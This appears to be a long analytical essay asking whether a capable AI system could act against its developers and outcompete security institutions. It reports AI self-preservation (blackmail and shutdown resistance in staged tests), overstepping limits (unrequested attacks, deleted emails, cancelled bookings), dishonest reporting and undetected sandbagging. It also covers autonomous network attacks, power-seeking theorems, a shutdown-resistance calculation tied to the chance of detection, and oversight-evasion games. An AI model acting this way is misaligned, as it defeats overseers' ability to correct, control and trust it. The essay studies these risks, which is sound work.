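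Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that a superintelligence would be no harder to govern than a company. It is weaker support for premise 1, because it describes a machine that may never exist. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that, of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, corporations are closest to the collective one, although he reserved that term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. Today's AI agents don't cooperate perfectly either, and people can often see a better plan than theirs.

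One of the differences Yudkowsky describes between corporations and AI may matter even for moderately capable agents. An organisation that plans something terrible needs many people to go along with it, and any of them can refuse or talk to a journalist. A system made up of copies doesn't need those people, although the copies may not all behave the same way. But a corporation can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, which an AI system cannot. Comparing AI to a corporation can therefore make AI look too safe if one overlooks the first difference, or too powerful if one overlooks the second.

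### What tests of hacking ability have measured

A system in hiding would need to be able to break into other people's computers. AISI tests this ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company's network, requires 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

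In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. However, the network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks to which it already had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

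A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. A small gain in reliability at each step can explain a sudden rise in success at a long task like The Last Ones. If all 32 of its steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from about 96.3% to about 98.4% would raise the chance of finishing from 30% to 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and ten attempts are few enough for luck to account for part of the change.

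AISI measures the trend with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take human experts. In AISI's tests, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon for software engineering, a broader skill, has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

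These figures are rougher than they look. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer show how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail. Some of AISI's choices, such as a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task, make the results too low. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

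Time horizons are also measured on self-contained problems. A 12-hour task takes one expert about one and a half working days. A full working year for one person is more than seven doublings longer, and a major investigation takes many people much longer than a year.

By December 2026, AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security and that nobody planted a way in. The only guidance the models received was the goal of taking control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

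The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. That was its fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives its median run as 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

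The same report lists the conditions that made the task easier. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. An automatic program guarded the computers, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack, and one important Windows protection was off. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models access to internal services that they should have had to gain for themselves, although they still had no passwords. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, said the results were not evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team". He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

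GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, running the 30,000 agents in the staff-hours example all year would cost almost $2.9 billion, or nearly $8 million a day. A large lab could afford this for a project it cared about. An escaped system would have to earn or steal the money, or steal the computing power, without anyone noticing the loss. The price of a given ability may fall, as it did between the two Astra models.

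AISI's search of its own platform comes closer to a contest with a real institution. The agents began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. They found a five-step route that AISI's engineers could follow once they saw it but would probably not have found in a routine review. One model found it for less than £150. A basic commercial alarm system did not flag the agents' activity, but a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic. On this narrow task, a cheap agent did better than a specialist government body's normal checks, and whether that body would have caught a real intruder depended on which monitoring it had installed.

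### Capability and power

Even a system that could break into any network would not necessarily have power over the people who own it. This distinction between capability and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that intelligence is hard to define and does not lie on a single scale, and that we should worry about power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that humans gained it mainly through knowledge and tools. Our brains have hardly changed since ancient times, but our ability to alter the planet's climate would make us seem superintelligent to people who lived before modern technology.

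Narayanan and Kapoor add a step to the usual argument. They say that greater capability leads to catastrophe only if it first gives an AI system greater power and people then lose control of that power. Many who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that a powerful system would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from gaining that power by limiting what they may do, monitoring them and leaving important decisions to people. They expect this to happen partly by itself, because organisations won't trust a system with serious decisions until it has proved reliable on less serious ones.

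Grace supports part of this view. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help people get their way, and she sees no reason to think an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh a disadvantage in everything else. People of ordinary ability often have authority over cleverer people. An AI system would also start with a handicap, because nobody can be sure what its aims are.

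The Zero Energy test suggests that on a computer network, an AI system's capability can give it power directly. The models started without passwords and gained control of the research systems, though nobody had granted it. In a real company, that control would have been fragile, since staff who noticed could have disconnected the machines. But it might have lasted long enough for the models to copy files or move elsewhere.

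A second reply is that people hand over power willingly. Companies give agents access to email, code and payments because this makes the agents more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution, which seems right for a hospital or a court, where mistakes are visible and somebody is liable for them. Their argument is weaker for the labs, because the labs' internal systems can have privileged access. AI systems could also gain power through persuasion. Grace imagines a world in which people are suspicious of AI systems and deny them property and votes, but some may still give them power because the systems argue so movingly that they are an oppressed minority.

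Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that institutions will have AI too. Grace makes the same point when she calls human-level capability a moving target, because the fair comparison is with people who have the best available tools. For example, AISI used models to search its own platform, and engineers then fixed the weaknesses the models found. But institutions may get this advantage late, because labs use new models internally first. An agency that used one copy of a model to search for another would also have to trust the system it was investigating.

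So premise 1 is true of some narrow tasks but unproven for whole agencies. AI systems have found and exploited weaknesses faster or more cheaply than the people responsible for finding them, mostly in tests without active defenders. To outcompete a security agency, a system would have to keep its copies running and paid for over months while a team with legal powers and its own AI tools searched for them. None of AISI's tests measured this. Zero Energy covers only the stage from a foothold inside a network to control of it, and AISI plans a version that starts outside the network.

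## Why a capable system might act against its developers' wishes

A system strong enough to defeat an institution is dangerous only if it does something people would need to stop. Premise 2 is that it could do so even if nobody at the lab intended it.

A capable system might act against its developers' wishes in two main ways. Training can teach a model to overreach, which means exceeding what its operators authorised in order to finish a task or earn a score. An agent could also take up instrumental goals, such as gaining money or computing power or staying switched on, which help with many different aims. An agent has a goal in this sense if its choices reliably steer towards some outcome, as a chess program's choices steer towards checkmate, whether or not it has feelings.

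### How training can reward the wrong thing

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes several cases in which the training score did not match what the developers wanted, although he doubts that they show anything catastrophic. In one experiment, an agent lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its score depended on the height of the top of the red brick. It learned to stand the red brick on end instead.

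Training could make a model more likely to take shortcuts its developers don't want. Suppose a model learning to program takes a shortcut in 20 of every 100 attempts, for example by opening a file it has no permission to use. Honest attempts pass the automatic check half the time, and shortcuts pass 90% of the time. The check then rewards 40 honest attempts and 18 shortcuts, so shortcuts make up 31% of the rewarded attempts. If each new round of attempts had the same mix as the rewarded attempts before it, shortcuts would make up 45% of the rewarded attempts in the second round and 72% in the fourth. Real training changes the weights more gradually, but it also favors shortcuts for as long as the check doesn't distinguish them from honest work.

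Training can also go wrong when the score correctly measures what developers want, because more than one goal may earn a high score. Thorstad's examples include an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also came to value keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many, then cut down whole forests elsewhere. An office agent could fail in a similar way. If its permissions never restricted it during training, the goals "finish the task" and "finish the task within your permissions" would have earned the same scores, and the difference would show only when its permissions first did restrict it.

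Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple and that language models understand what people mean. He tested this with Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

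This is good evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do after many hours of work on a task. Reinforcement learning rewards actions, and a model can act against a rule it can explain.

### Goals that serve almost any aim

Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a robot whose only goal is to play chess will resist attempts to turn it off unless its builders are very careful, because it can't play chess while it is off. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, posted on his Self-Aware Systems website in 2013, he adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It might also make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing any one would matter less.

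*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a general argument in two parts. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not share human values. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals would be likely to pursue some of the same means. Bostrom lists these as survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

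Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, put part of the idea into mathematics. They used a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and the actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. They define the power of a state *s* as

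Power(*s*) = (1 − γ) / γ × E[V(*s*) − r(*s*)].

V(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, and r(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and is higher the more the agent counts future rewards. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Power is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is very close to 1, a state from which the agent can settle into any of *n* final states has a power of *n* / (*n* + 1). This is 1/2 if there is only one final state, such as "off", and 3/4 if there are three.

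Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and settle into any of three others. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so a patient agent would stay on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this. Under certain conditions, if one action leads to all the kinds of future that another leads to, and perhaps more, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. They conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

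Turner and colleagues show that the tendency to seek power has exceptions. Gaining power can be a detour, so an action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be the best one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theory from perfectly optimal agents to any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that trained agents will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward from their training. They may not optimise it, because training can instead produce habits that happened to score well.

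### A worked shutdown choice

Suppose an agent is partway through a task when it learns that its operators may switch it off. Let *p* be the chance that they do so and R the value of finishing the task, measured by the agent's own goal. If the agent does nothing, it finishes with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is (1 − *p*)R. It could instead interfere with the shutdown. Let *c* be the cost of resisting, *q* the chance that the operators catch it, and L the penalty if they do. If resistance always works, its expected value is R − *c* − *q*L. Resisting is better when this is larger than (1 − *p*)R, which simplifies to

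*p*R > *c* + *q*L.

If *p* = 0.2, *R* = 10, *c* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 10, then *pR* is 2 and *c* + *qL* is 1.5, so the agent resists shutdown. If the operators would catch it 30% of the time instead of 10%, *c* + *qL* rises to 3.5 and the agent lets the shutdown happen. The two quantities are equal when the chance of detection is 15%.

The calculation assumes a lot about the agent. It must have a goal that extends past the moment of shutdown, or R would be zero. It must compare the expected results of its options, using reasonable estimates of *p* and *q*, and choose the better one. It also needs a way of resisting that works. If resistance succeeds only three times in four, the gain falls from 2 to 1.5 and equals the loss.

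Finally, *c* has to be small. A lab might raise *c* by training an agent to avoid interfering with shutdown for its own sake. If *c* were above 2, the agent would comply even with no chance of getting caught. An agent that complies only because of the penalty is less safe, because it would resist whenever detection became unlikely enough. This connects premise 2 to premise 1, since a system that is better at hiding than its overseers are at searching faces a low *q*.

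### What the theorems leave open

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. In the shutdown example, the instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to think that *p*R is above zero, but it does not follow that *p*R is larger than *c* + *q*L.

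Gallow then tests the thesis by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. For any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, so she would have no bias against shutdown if "off" and "on" were two fixed outcomes. A bias appears when one option leads to more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten equally promising prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait.

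Keeping options open in this sense can mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Her bias towards having more choices makes her more likely to play.

Gallow finds two other biases. If her desires follow a normal distribution, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. She will also often keep her present desires. Suppose that keeping them would let her choose between two outcomes, while changing them would commit her to a single outcome. She then compares the better of two random values with one random value, and if all three come from the same distribution, she prefers to keep her desires two times in three. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. He also warns that one choice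 can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal has not failed to take the means to any goal it still has. The second problem is more basic. Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds that neither of the two main kinds of account supports the dangerous conclusion.

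Thorstad's main objection is about how far agents would pursue power. Most people want money, but fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of humanity. He says the argument for catastrophe must show that many intelligent agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation states, which may seek power without destroying all their rivals, partly because they may care at least a little about their rivals' people.

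He makes three specific criticisms of the theorems:

- An agent that avoids shutdown isn't necessarily trying to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they offer this as a conjecture.
- Developers could replace the "off" state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours entering it over staying in the ordinary world. That would make the danger easy to fix. Perhaps a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.
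- Counting the possible arrangements of rewards says little about which one an agent will have. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each extra crime on the list adds many more arrangements in which a crime comes out on top. It does not make him more likely to commit one.

The last two criticisms seem right to me as objections to inferring a probability from the theorems, since a lab does not choose an agent's goals at random. But they are weaker objections to the shutdown example, which starts from an agent with one particular goal. Gallow's random desires also differ from the desires that training produces. Training on long tasks may reward persistence and make resistance to shutdown more likely than it would be with random desires, while training in obedience may make it less likely.

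Premise 2 also requires less than the catastrophe Thorstad has in mind. An agent would satisfy it by keeping hidden copies of itself running to finish some dull job, even as the lab and the police tried to stop it. That behavior is far more serious than taking one shortcut, though the agent need not seek anything close to ruling the world.

### LeCun on the survival instinct

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks people wrongly expect machines to have human drives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that the urge to survive and dominate comes from evolution. They argue that AI systems, which did not evolve by natural selection, have no such urge unless somebody gives them one.

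There is good reason not to assume that a machine fears death, but the shutdown inequality does not depend on such a fear. The agent gains from staying on only because it can then finish its task. Russell made this point in a public exchange with LeCun, using the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is switched off. LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such a simple objective without building in safeguards, and that designers could correct problems as they appeared.

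LeCun's reply works if designers can choose the machine's objective, but current training methods don't guarantee that they can. A model also learns from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people and fictional robots often fight to stay alive, and it may reproduce that behavior without having any survival instinct of its own.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

After several AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, many news reports said they had "gone rogue". Deven Desai, who studies technology law at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. He argues that developers who don't specify what software may do should not be surprised when it tries every option that serves its objective. He also thinks the term excuses companies too much by suggesting that they could have done little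 to prevent the incidents.

Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, compares such an agent to a navigation system told to reach the airport as fast as possible. A human driver knows not to cut through a playground, but a system that minimises only travel time might send the car through a park without malice. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls the word “rogue” an unhelpful anthropomorphism, though he takes the incidents seriously.

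In *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a group that campaigns against superintelligence, defends the opposite view. He cites three incidents within three weeks. In one, an agent kept deleting a Meta safety director's emails after she told it to stop. Krueger calls the incidents a pattern. They may be, but the number of reports also depends on how many people use agents and how closely journalists are watching.

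The critics are right that a company has made a mistake if it gives an agent a badly designed task and too much access, and that the word "rogue" can hide this. But their explanation does not make premise 2 less likely, because a badly designed task can lead to misalignment as easily as anything resembling a secret plan can. The car in Trent's example would be just as dangerous to children whatever the navigation system "wanted". The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to want power to do damage. According to Ajeya Cotra, a METR investigator quoted by Techdirt, they had found a general way to cheat on their test.

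The clearer limits that the critics propose would help but may not be enough. CSIRO's *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, argues that nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find, and that even a clear rule works only if the agent knows when it applies. In one of its examples, developers told agents they were in a simulation but had mistakenly given them access to real systems. In the email case, the owner had also told the agent not to act without her approval, so "it did what it was told" does not explain its behavior.

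What to do depends on the cause. If an agent acts against its developers' wishes because its instructions are unclear, the developers can write better ones, but if it behaves the same way when the instructions are clear, the problem lies in the model.

### What models have done in staged tests

Anthropic published the best-known tests of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers a job handling email at a fictional company, usually with a harmless business goal. Each model then found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote in their chain of thought that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, so GPT-4o's good answers to Thorstad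 offer only limited reassurance.

Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. In another scenario, which the researchers considered even more artificial, the models could choose whether the executive died, and most of those tested let him die in at least some runs. Krueger describes this result as AI systems being "willing to kill to survive", which leaves out how unusual the situation was.

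Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when its reasoning described the situation as real, compared with 6.5% when its reasoning described it as a test, so treating the story as fiction probably does not explain the blackmail. Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards do not blackmail anyone in this evaluation. This suggests that training can remove the behaviour, at least in scenarios the lab already knows about, though newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

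Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether AI models would allow a shutdown. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. The full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to, and small changes in wording greatly affected the rate.

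Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought ambiguous instructions might explain the resistance, since the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, and o3 stopped resisting. This supports the critics of the word "rogue", at least for that model. It also fits the inequality, because a clearer order gives a model more reason not to resist. The later Palisade results are harder to explain by ambiguity alone. In 2026, Palisade ran a similar test with a language model controlling a robot dog. The model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

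Researchers have tested whether newer models exceed their instructions during security work. In September 2026, AISI reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, and all the tests were simulated.

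That is a rise of more than four and a half times, but it may not mean that Astra is more inclined to overreach. The figures count completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as tendency. If both models began such attacks equally often but Astra finished more of them, its rate would still be higher. The cause matters a great deal for premise 2, but the victims of a real attack would suffer the same harm either way.

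### What happens in ordinary use

A weakness of staged tests is that researchers may search through many strange situations until one produces bad behaviour. A 96% rate in one story doesn't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, which requires observing normal use. Testing under pressure is still useful because it can show what a model is capable of doing. *Study Future AI Needs Stronger Safeguards*, from UMIACS at the University of Maryland, quotes a researcher who compares current safety standards to checking a car's brakes in a parking lot, when the danger is how they work at 150 miles per hour.

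CSIRO describes a case in which a user asked an agent to book gym classes. The agent found that the booking software did not enforce its displayed limits, so it booked further ahead than the gym allowed. When the user asked it to move them up a waiting list, it cancelled somebody else's reservation. Nobody had threatened to replace the agent or told it to succeed at all costs.

For *Scheming in the Wild* (March 2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. It found almost 700 incidents in which an AI system appeared to deceive its user or act against their wishes, and the monthly number rose about fivefold over the period.

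This is a count of public reports, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. People are much more likely to post a transcript when something has gone wrong, and some posts may be misleading or incomplete. The number of people using agents was also growing. If it tripled over those months, a fivefold rise in reports would mean only about 1.7 times as many reports per user. But many incidents never appear on social media, and users may not notice well-hidden ones.

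Even so, the count makes it hard to argue that overreach happens only in laboratories. It is less informative about agents that hold on to an unwanted goal while their developers try to stop them, which is the kind premise 2 needs when combined with the other premises. Most of the evidence on such agents so far comes from staged tests, and the results change considerably with the wording of the instructions.

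## How labs try to keep control, and where the methods weaken

Even if a capable system pursued something its developers did not intend, the lab might prevent the behaviour or catch it early. Premise 3 is that the lab's methods could fail to do either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's approach as "defense in depth", meaning several protections, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm or raise an alarm. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more tools and people, OpenAI depends more on the model behaving well on its own.

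Extra layers of control help most when they fail for different reasons. If a network fault lets an agent out of its sandbox, a monitor that reads the agent's actions may still detect the escape. But a system more capable than its overseers might be better at both finding network faults and recognising tests, so several layers could weaken together.

### Training for intended behaviour

The most useful protection would be a model that stays within its limits without anybody enforcing them. It is the only protection that would still work if a copy ended up on somebody else's machine. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls it the primary lever against misaligned behaviour.

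In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a lab collects people's judgements of a model's answers and uses them to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Those predictions then serve as the score for training the original model. People work slowly, and their judgements go out of date when the lab changes its rules. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a supplement in which developers write simple statements about an answer, such as "contains disallowed content", and combine them into rules for scoring it.

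Training can cover only a small part of what a model will meet in use, so the lab has to hope that good behaviour carries over. There is some evidence that it does. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that researchers added a small number of realistic conversations to a model's training and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating on unrelated tasks. Anthropic instead trains its models on a written "constitution" that explains why it wants certain behaviour. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

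Some failures have ordinary causes. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. This is encouraging for premise 3, because a lab can fix such a fault once it finds it.

OpenAI tried to measure the overall effect for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of coding agents, cut each conversation off before the final turn, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each complete it. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's at this level of severity or above.

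That is a fall of more than half, although at Astra's rate a million such tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. Part of the fall might also be due to the monitor missing more behaviour, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

A newer model isn't guaranteed to be better aligned than the last one, either. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of why OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI's training had made these problems worse, but the company found them in testing before release.

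### A weaker judge and a stronger system

Reinforcement learning can only be as good as its scorer. A person can check a short program by reading it, but might need months to check one with 100,000 lines, and could still miss a flaw that the program's author understood better. Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

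In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied a small version of the problem in which they knew the right answers. They had a weak model label a set of questions, with some mistakes, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. The stronger model usually outperformed the weak one. It already knew much from pretraining, so it needed the labels only to identify the task. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of GPT-2 and came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked less well at training a model to predict people's preferences, which is what a reward model does.

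The researchers measured success by how much of the lost performance the student recovered. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 90% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If it scores 78% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 18 of the 30 missing points, or 60%. With a system beyond human ability, nobody would have the correct answers, so nobody could calculate this figure. The student may also learn the teacher's consistent mistakes. For example, if graders tend to believe confident answers, the student will learn to sound confident.

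Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to make the judge's job easier. Two strong models argue for different answers to a question, a weaker judge picks the winner, and the winner gets a high score. This should help if the judge needs less ability to understand a flaw that a debater points out than to find it alone. But some false claims may be easier to defend than the truth, and the debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

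Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games, with one side as the "Guard", or overseer, and the other as the "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Guard's score in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

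1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard 400 points behind therefore wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%. But a 400-point gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in skill at a particular game. Engels and colleagues found that skill at a game typically rises with general ability between two limits. A model below the lower limit can't play properly, and a model above the upper limit doesn't play any better as its general ability rises.

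They then calculated how likely nested oversight is to succeed. In this method, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. The table shows their results when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
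| Mafia | Work out in discussion which player is the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Nesting has limited benefit because every check in the chain has to succeed. If skill at a game rises point for point with general ability and neither side has a built-in advantage, a single check across the 400-point gap succeeds 9.1% of the time. Adding one overseer in between splits the gap into two 200-point checks. Each succeeds 24% of the time, so the chance that both succeed is only 5.8%. If the game instead favours the Guard by 300 points between equally able players, one check succeeds 36% of the time, a chain of two 41% and a chain of three 38%. An intermediate overseer helps in this second case only because the game already favours the Guard.

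A lab can try to choose tasks on which checking is easier than cheating. Oversight worked best in Debate because stronger judges judged better, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdini, the model that writes flaws into code, far more than the Guard, the model that looks for them. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write flaws that worked, but those flaws were no harder to spot.

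These figures don't estimate how often a real lab would fail, because the models were playing roles, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. The Houdini was also trying to win, so the rates correspond to premise 3, assuming premise 2 holds. Still, a success rate of about one in two is far from what other industries accept. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

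More capable systems can also help the overseers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers built from its own models had mitigated all ten failures it gave them. This is good evidence that AI can speed up repairs once somebody has identified a fault, but weaker evidence that it can help with faults nobody has found. A lab that relies on automated researchers also has to judge their work.

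### Tests, and models that recognise them

A lab tests both what a model can do, such as break into a network, and what it tends to do when it has the chance. A test of ability is accurate only if the model tries. According to METR, labs' safety policies commonly include full elicitation, which means taking steps to bring out a model's best performance so that the test doesn't underestimate it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, the model could do so without being detected, even by monitors built to catch it. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags when nobody asks it to, but a poor score from a model with this skill is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability.

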